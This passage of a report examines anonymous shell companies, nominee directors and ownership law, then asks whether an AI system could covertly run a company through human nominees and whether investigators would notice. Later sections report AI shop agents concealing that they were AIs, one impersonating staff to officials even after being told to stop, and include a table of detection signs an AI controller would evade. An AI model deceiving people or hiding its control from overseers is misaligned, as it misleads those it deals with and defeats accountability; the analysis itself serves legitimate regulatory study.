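They also varied the emails at random to see whether firms were more careful with riskier customers. In *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe the ordinary customer as coming from a small, rich country with little corruption. A second customer worked in government procurement in a very corrupt country, and a third was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for an Islamic charity. Other emails mentioned the FATF's rule or the legal penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

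Firms did not reply to about 61% of the approaches. Of the replies they did send, 48% fell short of the full identification standard, including 22% that asked for no identification.

Outside the United States, firms offered a company with no identification in response to 8.9% of emails from the suspicious procurement official, about the same as for ordinary customers (8.7%), and 5.4% of emails from the suspicious charity worker. Much of this gap arose because fewer firms answered the charity worker. Among the firms that did reply, 13% were willing to form his company without identification, compared with 16% for the ordinary customer and 19% for the official. Mentioning the FATF made little difference. In the United States, mentioning that the tax authority enforced disclosure reduced the rate from 11.1% to 7.6%.

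The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to be offered an untraceable company. It was about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD, 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in offshore financial centres. American firms usually ignored the emails, but 274 of the 660 that replied required no identification. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, likewise found that firms in tax havens complied more than those in OECD countries, and that emails invoking international law affected their behaviour.

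Offshore centres had tightened their laws under pressure from larger countries, which may explain part of the difference. Findley and colleagues found that firms complied better in jurisdictions whose written rules were stricter in 2010, but the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 approaches. The share that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Outright refusals also rose, from 10.5% to 14.5%. The researchers warn against reading much into small changes, because they had found more firms the second time and some of the original ones had closed. But the results show no visible improvement after a decade of new rules.

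The results may overstate how easy it is to get an anonymous company, because the researchers recorded what firms asked for by email, and a firm could have demanded a passport later. The test was also fairly easy for firms to pass, since a nominee with a genuine passport would satisfy even a fully compliant firm.

### Banks, assessors and police

Banks are supposed to catch what formation agents miss. Findley, Nielson and Sharman also formed real shell companies and used them to ask internationally connected banks around the world for accounts (*Banking bad?*, 2024). Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. The researchers report that the banks barely distinguished between them, if at all. Offering more money also made little difference, which suggests that the banks were following routines rather than weighing risk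 against profit.

The FATF's assessments are consistent with this. In 2022 it rated 76% of countries satisfactory on adopting its recommendations but only 21% on effectiveness, according to CoinGeek. Cointelegraph's *Half of assessed jurisdictions don't have 'adequate laws and regulatory structures'* reports that 9% were "substantially effective" in the area that includes ownership transparency. These are assessors' grades for whole countries, so they don't show how many controllers are missed.

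The FATF is carrying out a new round of assessments. In April 2026 it rated Italy's defences broadly effective but criticised the country for blocking access to its ownership database, even for law enforcement, according to MoneyLaundering.com's *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026). In June it adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye, which it planned to publish in the autumn (FATF, 2026).

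Detection achieves little if nobody acts on it. Tax Policy Associates (2025) found that banks had reported fake British companies set up under their names. In one case the police called it a civil matter, and in another they said they could do nothing until a victim came forward. Companies House replaced the name of a fake "UBS Group AG Ltd" with a number, but the people behind it then renamed it "Goldman Sachs Finance Ltd".

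### The chief executive who did not exist

Elizabeth Newman was, on paper, the director and person with significant control of two British crypto exchanges, Zedxion and Zedcex. In February 2026 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, reported in *The Cat and the Stock-Footage CEO* that she appeared to be fictitious. The journalists concluded that she was a front for Babak Zanjani, an Iranian financier whom an Iranian court had once sentenced to death for embezzling oil money.

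The woman presented as Newman in a promotional video came from stock footage titled "Pretty black woman talking to camera". Iran International's *Fake CEO and cat photos help uncover billion-dollar IRGC crypto network* (2026) reports that OCCRP found no passport record or migration history for Newman. This established that the named controller was false but did not identify the real one.

The register itself contained a much better lead. The Jerusalem Post reports that a "Babak Morteza" became Zedxion's director in October 2021, and that his details matched Zanjani's. Newman replaced him on 10 August 2022. Days later, Zedcex was incorporated at the same Covent Garden address, with Newman as its director. Many unrelated companies use that address, so it was weak evidence alone, but the shared director and the timing made coincidence unlikely.

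Both exchanges filed accounts as dormant companies. In *How Two UK-registered Companies Moved Over a Billion in Stablecoins*, TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis, linked about $1 billion that passed through them to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a branch of the Iranian military. It did this partly by matching the exchanges' wallets to ones that Israel had listed as the Guard's property. TRM put the Guard's share at roughly 56% of the exchanges' volume, which implies a total of less than $2 billion. The US Treasury's figure for Zedcex alone is more than $94 billion, so the two figures must measure different things, but either is far too high for a dormant company.

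More personal clues brought the investigation closer to Zanjani. His name was in the metadata of a document Zedxion had published, and he had promoted Zedcex in a YouTube video. His partner, Solmaz Bani, had registered internet domains connected to the exchanges. Zedxion's Telegram channel had shown a cat with a purple bell on its collar, and what looked like the same cat appeared on Bani's Facebook page. Furniture in Zanjani's posts matched furniture in pictures linked to the exchanges.

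The cat and the sofa gave the journalists reason to connect a household to a business, though they would not prove control in court. The domain registrations were stronger evidence because they showed Bani doing work for the exchanges. DomainTools, which studies internet infrastructure, found that the people and domains in the network stayed the same while its companies came and went.

The United States had already sanctioned Zanjani and both exchanges on 30 January, four weeks before OCCRP published its findings. In July it sanctioned Bani for registering websites for his companies, and his sister for her role in a diamond business that had supported Zedxion, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Further Dismantles Iranian Financier Zanjani’s Network*. Companies House began dissolving Zedxion for giving false information. According to OCCRP's *US Sanctions Family of Iranian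 Tycoon in Crackdown on Alleged IRGC Crypto* (2026), Zanjani denies any commercial relationship with the people and companies outside Iran that the United States sanctioned.

If a real woman had been paid to take Newman's role, Britain's new identity checks would not have stopped her, and reporters looking for evidence that she existed would have found it.

### Remote workers and their American helpers

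North Korea sends skilled IT workers abroad, many of them to China and Russia, to take remote jobs with American companies under other people's identities. The scheme earns the government up to $600 million a year, according to UN estimates reported in Fortune (2025). The workers do not control the companies that employ them, so shadow-director law does not apply to them. But they show how people who never enter the United States can do business there by paying Americans to do whatever must be done in person.

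Christina Chapman, of Arizona, helped overseas workers get jobs at 309 American companies. Employers sent laptops to her home, which made the work appear to come from the United States. She posted 49 devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. When agents searched her home in October 2023, they seized more than 90 laptops, and her notes recorded which company and identity went with each one. She also received the workers' wages in her bank accounts and sent money overseas.

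The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The IRS does not say there what first led agents to her. Such schemes may raise suspicion through the tax system, since employers report wages in the names of real people who never earned them.

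Fortune reports that Chapman told the FBI she had no idea North Korea was involved. If that was true, she could not have named the government receiving the money, even if she had answered every question honestly.

American agents have continued to find the helpers. In September 2026 they searched more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas. In October, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026) reported that they had seized about 187 devices. Prosecutors had charged 14 people, but agents had arrested only two. Both were Americans accused of helping workers earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies, according to Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (2026). Prosecutors also described a shell company that received laptops from employers and passed the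 wages on. Another American, whom they did not charge, ran it.

Employers have responded to the scheme by asking to see the people they hire. An FBI warning quoted by Greig says that the North Koreans now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews and meetings, give fingerprints and take urine tests. They also hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the work for a fraction of the salary. An employer who meets a new programmer may therefore be meeting someone who neither does the job nor decides who does it.

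### Clues that needed a human controller

The cat and the furniture were clues from Zanjani's personal life. The cat led to his partner, and he had lived with the furniture and posted pictures of it. Similarly, GVA Capital's managers knew that Kerimov's money was behind a Delaware trust because they had stayed at his estate and dealt with his nephew. A controller with no home, family or social life would have left none of this evidence.

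Other discoveries did not depend on who the controller was. A dormant company that moves a billion dollars is suspicious whoever runs it, and so is a house that receives laptops from dozens of employers. The tax investigators who noticed the Filipino directors needed only a list of names and addresses.

These impersonal clues were better at exposing a front than at identifying the person behind it. TRM's tracing connected the exchanges to the Revolutionary Guard, but Zanjani's name came from the company's filings, his own publicity and the people around him. Chapman's laptops and bank accounts were strong evidence against her, but because they were in her house and her name, they did less to identify the people she was fronting for.

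Payments can expose both the front and the controller if the controller spends the money. H's dividends might pay for a mortgage or a child's school fees, and those bills would have a name on them. If H left all the profits in Example Trading, the company's bank statements would show only payments for suppliers, wages, taxes and the director's fee.

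## Whether the law could name an AI system as the controller

Suppose an AI system takes over everything H did at Example Trading Ltd. The director still signs what arrives by email and the four nominees still hold the shares, but software now chooses the suppliers, approves the payments and writes the emails. The system is now an AI controller, meaning a system whose outputs determine what a company does while humans sign and appear for it. Nearly all the definitions that applied to H depend on the word "person", and software is not a person in law.

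### Why a bot cannot be a shadow director

*Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026) began as a lecture that Andrew Bell, Chief Justice of New South Wales, gave in Melbourne that May. He argues that an AI bot could not be a shadow director in Australia, where the definition is close to the British one. A company can be a shadow director because an Australian statute says that "person" includes companies, but no statute has given bots personhood. A company can't formally appoint a bot to its board either, because a director must be an individual aged at least 18.

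The answer is very probably the same in Britain. Section 251 also uses the word "person", which in British law includes companies but not software.

Bell then asks why a bot with real influence in a company's affairs should not be held to a director's standards, since the purpose of the definition, in the words he takes from *Deverell*, is to identify people with that influence. He leaves the question open, as judges often do with points they may later have to decide, but notes that a bot without legal personality cannot readily be held accountable. It has no money of its own to pay damages, and disqualifying it would be pointless if someone could start another copy. Bell therefore asks whether the AI's provider, the company using it, or both should be liable, and whether it matters that the user configured the system. Many providers are abroad, which makes them harder to sue.

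Some companies have announced AI "directors", but these are not hidden controllers. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, said it had put an algorithm called Vital on its board. Bell notes that Vital could observe but not vote. The firm also advertised Vital, whereas Example Trading's director presents the software's decisions as his own.

Parliament could add AI systems to section 251, but a court would then have to decide which system had given the instructions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, some of which no longer exist when the FBI asks about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. Investigators would find it hard to tell how many AI agents were involved, let alone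 which one was responsible. At Example Trading, one model might write the emails in March and a newer one in April, while several copies deal with suppliers. Section 251 requires the board to have a habit of following the controller's instructions, which is difficult to prove if nobody can tell whether the controller was the same throughout.

The law is much clearer about the human director, who breaches his duty of independent judgment by signing blindly, whoever or whatever wrote the email. Bell reaches a similar result in Australia, where directors may delegate their powers to a "person", which excludes a bot. A liquidator could therefore sue Example Trading's director without first establishing who or what sent his instructions.

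### Shares held for software

H's ownership of Example Trading depended on four declarations of trust. Software could not take H's place in those documents. LoPucki (2018) explains in *Algorithmic Entities* that the law treats an algorithm as property, so it cannot own anything or legally bind humans to carry out its decisions.

An English trust generally needs a beneficiary who can ask a court to enforce it, unless the trust is for charity. A declaration of trust in favour of an AI system would therefore probably fail. Who owned the shares would then depend on the facts, especially who had paid for them. If a human had supplied the money, a court might find that the nominees held the shares for that person. If the nominees had each paid a pound or two of their own money, they might own the shares outright.

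This could change which entries in the register of people with significant control are true. When H controlled the company, naming the nominee with 28% as the only PSC was false, because his shares counted as H's. If an AI system controls the company instead, there may be no other person for whom he holds the shares, so the same entry could be true even though he decides nothing. If each nominee held exactly 25% and no other human being had significant influence or control, the company could truthfully report that it had no registrable person.

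Countries that follow the FATF's three-step method would probably record the director, as the senior managing official. LoPucki points out that the FATF's definition of a beneficial owner makes no provision for companies run by algorithms. It is based on the assumption that a human being ultimately controls every company.

An AI system would also have trouble with a disobedient nominee. H could sue a nominee who kept the dividends, but an AI system has no standing to sue, and its agreement with a nominee would not be a contract. According to Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, only a person can be a principal or an agent. The system might still keep the nominee obedient by paying him regularly, controlling the passwords, or letting him believe that he worked for a human. A nominee who learned that he was working for an AI system might realise that he could keep the shares.

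This protection would be weaker if the AI system already ran another company. That company could own the shares, be the beneficiary of a trust and sue a nominee in its own name. The AI system would still have no rights, but it could decide how the company used its rights.

### Tornado Cash and Ooki DAO

American authorities have already tried to act against software that seemed to have no owner. Tornado Cash was a "mixer", a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users to make payments harder to trace. It ran on smart contracts, programs stored on a shared public ledger called a blockchain. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, and six people challenged the decision.

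In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a case about the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash. The court held that smart contracts nobody can alter are not "property" under the relevant sanctions law (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains that OFAC had no power to block the mixing code because the people behind the service had permanently given up control of it and nobody could stop anyone else from using it. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

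The decision gives an AI controller limited protection. BCLP doubts that the reasoning would apply where someone still has some control over the software. An AI system that runs a trading company needs a computer and electricity, and somebody can usually switch it off. Example Trading's bank balance and stock are also ordinary property, whatever the status of the software.

The other case involved an organisation with human participants. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain. Ooki DAO ran a platform for leveraged bets on cryptocurrency, which it had taken over from the company bZeroX. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American regulator, settled with bZeroX and its founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO. The CFTC delivered the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's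 website, and the court accepted this, according to Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules*.

According to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*, the CFTC argued that people who voted with their Ooki tokens had joined a group with a common purpose. It said this made the DAO an unincorporated association, which counts as a person under the Commodity Exchange Act. The court agreed in June 2023. The CFTC reports that the court fined the DAO $643,542 and ordered the DAO and the businesses hosting its website to shut the site down.

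Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* suggested that anyone who did might have been treated as a member and held personally liable. Because the court heard only one side, the judgment has limited value as a precedent.

The CFTC could treat Ooki DAO as a person because people had chosen to vote in it. Example Trading's nominees are less likely to count as an association, since each may know only an email address and they may have agreed nothing with each other. The order to the web hosts would be easier to copy, because a court that cannot name a company's controller can still, if it has the power, order the businesses the company depends on to stop serving it.

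Sanctions authorities have a simpler option, because Example Trading is itself a legal person. If the company helped a sanctioned government buy weapons, OFAC could sanction it by name without deciding who ran it. But the 50 Percent Rule, which would block all of H's companies at once, does not reach companies run by software that owns nothing. If an AI system ran 50 companies through unconnected nominees, OFAC would have to find each company.

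### The human being behind the software

Whether the law can find somebody to hold responsible depends largely on what people are still doing. The three main possibilities are that a person uses the AI system as a tool, that a person started it but no longer directs it, and that investigators find no responsible person.

| Test | A person uses the AI as a tool | A person started it but no longer directs it | Nobody responsible can be identified |
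|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow director | The user | Possibly the person who started it | Nobody |
| British PSC register | The user | That person, if they own enough of the company or can still take control | A nominee with more than 25%, or nobody |
| FATF method | The user | That person, or the nominee director | A nominee owner, or the nominee director |
| British control test | The user, if sanctioned | That person, if sanctioned and able to take control again | Nobody |
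| American 50 Percent Rule | The user, if sanctioned and the owner of half or more | That person, on the same conditions | Nobody, unless the nominees are sanctioned |
| Duty of independent judgment | The nominee director | The nominee director | The nominee director |

The easiest case is an AI system used as a tool. Suppose H tells an AI system which creditors to favour, and it writes to the director every day. H is still giving the instructions, even if H never reads the emails. An influential American summary of agency law treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way that nobody expected. Automating the correspondence would be very unlikely to stop H from being a shadow director.

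Suppose H told the system two years ago to "make money" and has not looked at it since. If H still owns the company through the nominees, the ownership tests apply even though H is passive. The British control test could also apply if H still has the password, because H could have the company run as H wished by giving the system new instructions. That test has caused banks a lot of trouble with Russian companies, but it might be useful against people who leave an AI system running unattended.

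Shadow directorship is harder to establish. H did not address the original instruction to the board, and may not know the company exists. A court might treat everything the software wrote as coming from H, particularly if H received the profits. If H received nothing and could no longer stop the system, it would be hard to argue that the board was accustomed to follow H's instructions.

None of the tests would normally identify the AI's provider as the controller. Selling access to a model is different from telling a board what to do, and the PSC guidance exempts ordinary suppliers. But if a government sanctioned a provider that could alter its model's outputs, then on a literal reading of regulation 7 the provider might control every company the model ran. That resembles the argument that President Putin controls every company in Russia, and the limits judges have suggested would probably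 exclude most of the companies using the model. A provider that secretly redirected its customers' businesses would soon lose those customers. If someone else had downloaded the model and was running it independently, the provider might have no power over it.

### A company with no human members

In all these situations, nominees hold the shares for the AI system. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that it may not need them. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern 2014) suggests that software could do business through a limited liability company (LLC) with no members. In an LLC, an American type of company, the owners are called "members" and a private operating agreement sets most of the internal rules. The agreement could say that the company will do whatever a piece of software decides. If the last member then left and the company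 survived, the software could make contracts and own property through it without being a person itself.

Matthew Scherer objected that courts would not let an LLC continue without members. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, replies that this definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute describes when an LLC with no members is not dissolved. That shows an LLC can survive for a time without members, but it is weaker evidence that New York meant to let one do so forever.

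Bayern's argument does not depend entirely on memberless companies, because two LLCs could be each other's only member, and neither would then have a human member. LoPucki doubts Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless companies but accepts that this arrangement could work. Bayern also argues that one permissive state would be enough, because American courts generally judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed.

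LoPucki calls a company run by software without human participation an "algorithmic entity", and warns that such companies would have their greatest advantage in crime. They have no bodies to imprison, do not fear death or capture, and can copy themselves. The definition excludes any system that its human creator can still modify, so most companies that rely heavily on AI would not meet it.

LoPucki proposes four changes to the law. Governments would regulate advanced AI directly, by requiring certain features in the software and checking for them. They would also prohibit algorithms from controlling companies, make every company reveal its beneficial owners, and automate international cooperation so that investigators could trace money in real time. LoPucki doubts that this will happen soon enough, because governments earn money by registering companies and founders can incorporate wherever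 the rules are weakest.

A small test in Delaware supports the concern about weak checks. The state requires corporations' directors to be human, but LoPucki filed a corporation's 2016 annual report without naming one. Delaware accepted the payment and in August 2017 still listed the corporation as in good standing. The test showed only that Delaware had not enforced the requirement on one form, and it gave no evidence that software was running corporations there.

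LoPucki was also pessimistic about an American ownership register, citing a forecast that gave an earlier bill a 1% chance of passing. Congress did create a register, but the Treasury later exempted American companies, so an American LLC with no human members would have nothing to report.

Bayern replies that a company run by software would still have to obey ordinary regulation, and that legislatures could repeal the statutes he relies on. The company would also have to defend itself in court, and if it couldn't hire a lawyer when sued, it could lose by default, as Ooki DAO later did.

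Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, argues that control by software is less radical than it looks, because business corporations have been separate from human beings since the 17th century. Directors already serve a company's capital rather than the people who supplied it. This fairly answers the claim that putting software in charge would make the company a wholly new kind of thing, but it is less reassuring about enforcement. A court can disqualify a human director who serves the company's capital too ruthlessly, and he has savings and a reputation to lose.

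The dispute about LLCs may matter less than it appears to. Britain requires every company to have a human director, so Bayern's structure could not replace Example Trading's board, though a foreign LLC could own the company's shares. An AI system that can persuade people to act as nominees can use an ordinary company and doesn't need a gap in the LLC statutes.

### Denying or granting legal status

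Some legislators want to settle the question by declaring that AI systems are not persons. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would have barred AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

Laws like these would prevent an AI system from claiming a company's property as its own. They would also confirm that the software at Example Trading cannot be a shadow director, but they would not help a liquidator there, because nobody has claimed that the software is a person. A ban on appointing AI directors would not affect a human director who follows the software's instructions.

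In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that some robots might become "electronic persons" with liabilities of their own. Arbel and colleagues propose a more developed version, which they call an algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. Every official act would need a digital certificate. The owners would give one to an AI manager, which could then give other AI systems narrower permissions, such as permission to buy stock but not to borrow.

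The certificate would connect each act to the corporation and its owners. Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the AI systems directly. They argue that any system with goals needs resources, particularly computing power, which the corporation would hold. If the corporation had to pay damages, the systems running it would have less to spend on their goals, so they would have a reason to obey the law. They would also have a reason to keep the certificate away from systems with different goals. Corporations that failed to do this would tend to run out of money, and the survivors would behave more like single agents that courts could deter.

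This depends on AI systems responding to costs fairly consistently and being unable to do better outside the scheme. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and discuss legal mandates. But an AI system with a cooperative nominee could ignore such a mandate and run an ordinary company, and the human owner of an A-corp could be a nominee too.

### Looking for whoever benefits

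Knobel approaches the problem through ownership. Writing for the Tax Justice Network in 2025, he describes four cases:

1. A human being controls the company and uses AI to invent a false identity for the register.
2. A human being controls the company and uses AI to automate its registration.
3. A human being registers the company but lets AI control it.
4. AI both registers and controls the company.

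Knobel thinks the first two cases add little to existing problems with nominees and ready-made companies, because a person is still in control and the main difficulty is detecting the false identity or the mass registration. He considers the last two more serious because a definition based on control may not identify anyone. He distinguishes them from a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another, where the person who set the prices has already made the decisions. Someone without technical knowledge who paid for an AI service, and could not predict or influence what it did, has not made its decisions in this way.

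Knobel would count anyone who benefits from the company, especially financially, as a beneficial owner. Colombia's definition already includes benefits such as the right to dividends. If Example Trading's AI system sent its profits each month to the person who had started it, that person would be a beneficial owner under his definition, even without shares or any remaining control. To find such people, registrars would need to know about a company's bank accounts and payments as well as its shareholders.

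The definition would need limits, because employees, landlords, suppliers and charities that receive donations all benefit from a company. If an AI system gave its profits to an animal shelter, calling the shelter a beneficial owner would be unfair and would not help anyone control the software. An AI system might also spend all its income on computing power and expansion, leaving no one to name except the people it paid for ordinary work. The proposal is therefore much better suited to people who profit from AI systems they claim not to control than to systems that work for nobody.

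### The human who must be there

Knobel's other proposal would apply even if nobody received the profits. In ACAMS Today, he argues that every company should have at least one human who is verified and liable. Officials would check for this person when the company was formed and whenever its ownership changed, since an AI system could otherwise buy an existing company. Countries could require that the person live locally and that a licensed professional confirm the person exists. Because AI can fabricate convincing videos, Knobel would suspend remote company formation until there was a reliable way to check them.

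Britain already has part of this system. Every company must have at least one human director, and new directors must verify their identities, though most can do so with an app instead of in person. But a verified director is not normally liable for the company's debts. He may have to pay if he breaches his duties or trades wrongfully, but only after someone brings a claim and proves it.

But the human being Knobel requires may be a nominee. Philip Croshaw of Sark could have shown a genuine passport for every one of his companies. A rule that a human being must be present could even increase the demand for nominees, because every AI controller would need at least one.

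The reply is that liability would give the nominee a reason to refuse the job or report it. LoPucki cites some evidence from *The Puppet Masters*, a study of corruption cases in which investigators found that front men usually confessed and cooperated once the police came. But these nominees had already taken the job, so this is better evidence that nominees will talk than that they will refuse.

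People also accept legal risks for little money, as the director in the *Conticorp* case did. Greater liability might have made him more careful, but it would do little to deter someone who has no savings and could not pay a large judgment. An AI system could look for such people as easily as H could.

Compulsory insurance might help with that. Watson describes a proposal by John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller under which a company run by algorithms would be liable for their failures and would have to insure against them. An insurer would want to know what was making the company's decisions before insuring it. But a company that hid its use of AI would hide it from the insurer too, unless every company had to buy the insurance, which would be expensive for millions of honest businesses.

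The liability Knobel describes would matter most where no other human was involved, or was involved only very remotely. If the law were written that way, H's nominee could protect himself by identifying H. The AI system's nominee would have nobody to identify and would bear the liability himself, so he would have more reason than H's nominee to refuse.

The nominee would need to know that he was in that position, and someone who has only exchanged emails with his employer may not. If Britain extended its client checks from professional nominee directors to people who do the job once as a favour, a nominee who had never established that his client was human could not plead ignorance.

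## Whether investigators would notice a company run by an AI system

An investigator who reads the emails a nominee received may be no better than the nominee at telling whether a human wrote them. There appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI system covertly running a company through nominees, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because hardly anyone has had a reason to look. Knobel suggested in ACAMS Today that companies without humans may already exist and that perhaps nobody is checking.

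In many open trials, however, people have given an AI agent a business to run and published the results. An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as sending emails and placing orders, as well as answer questions. The trials give some idea of how much of H's work at Example Trading Ltd an AI agent could do, and what evidence it would leave.

### Shops, cafés and start-ups

In early 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, had Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

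The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while told people to pay into an account that did not exist. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better stock records and another AI agent as chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. The agents could not make payments themselves, so they had to go to a human before buying anything. They still needed "a great deal of human support", some of it to get them out of trouble. They were ready to agree a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, a type of contract American law has banned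 since 1958. Claudius also misunderstood a vote on the chief executive's name and announced that a member of staff had won the job.

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger premises with Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by its agent Luna. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants serve customers and fill the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, *AI Boss Fires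 Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, 2026).

Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. In two weeks it hired two baristas, negotiated with suppliers and took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

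The accountancy firm KPMG and the University of Amsterdam are running a five-year "zero person company" experiment. Five AI agents in executive roles started an online shop for personalised art, with a human supervisory board to monitor and coach them. *Can AI Run a Business?*, published by Britain's Institute of Directors, reports that the agents made things up, ignored instructions and sometimes stopped working. The researchers got much better results when they replaced them with what they call an "army of disposable agents", each doing a small task. That design would make it even harder for a court to find one continuous controller.

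Example Trading already has customers and suppliers, so the closest comparison may be Skyfall AI, a start-up that buys small digital businesses and runs them with a network of agents. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by November 2026 one of the three businesses had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another was 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. Skyfall supplied these figures, and they do not show how much of the growth came from the agents and how much from the owner.

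Agents with less supervision have done worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. One sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Another was inactive for over 40 hours.

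In a trial that began on 30 November 2026, three of the newest models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows a loss for all 15. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that together the businesses made 12 sales in 77 hours, for $825.91, and lost $2,742 before computing costs. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little.

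Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so this trial is weak evidence of what an agent could do in a year. Anthropic's shop, Andon Market and the Stockholm café all ran for longer, though with people helping. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

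Together, the trials suggest that an AI system could already do most of H's daily work, though it would make some strange mistakes and might lose money. Losses would not necessarily reveal the AI system, since many small companies run by people also lose money.

### Whom the agents told

All of these businesses operated openly. Andon Market's website calls the shop "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and quotes "Luna, Owner", although software cannot own a shop. According to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, a screen in the Stockholm café explains the experiment to customers. A known company had set up or bought each business, so anyone with a complaint could find a human to answer it.

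But some of the agents hid from people that they were AIs. Luna did not tell some job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would make hiring harder, according to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Mona wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing officials under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that they would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name.

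Bengt, an earlier Andon Labs agent, hired a man called Vadim to assemble a gym. It instructed him by phone and watched him through a camera, without telling him about the camera or that it was an AI. *Towards a happy future with AI employers* reports that Vadim had guessed Bengt was an AI because it "sounded like a bot" on the phone. He thought it was funny and had no complaints about the job, which paid ten times the minimum wage.

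Vadim's reaction suggests that a person who works out that his employer is software may see no reason to report it, particularly if the pay is good. A nominee who only receives emails would not have heard the voice that gave Bengt away.

### Which signs would survive

Investigators have mostly caught human controllers through their instructions, their money and their private lives. An AI controller would still give instructions and move money, but would have no private life. The table applies to an AI system with no human directing it or taking its profits.

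| Sign | Kept, weakened or lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the director | Kept | The director still needs to know what to sign |
| Payments and account records | Kept | The company still pays suppliers, staff and nominees |
| A nominee's ignorance of the business | Kept | He cannot explain decisions he did not make |
| Shared addresses and directors | Kept | A system that runs several companies may use the same nominees |
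| Gatekeepers' files | Weakened | They may describe a client whom nobody has met |
| Nominees who talk | Weakened | They can produce the emails but may not know what sent them |
| Prior ownership | Largely lost | Software cannot have owned the company, though its founder might have |
| Family ties | Lost | Software has no nephew to hold the shares |
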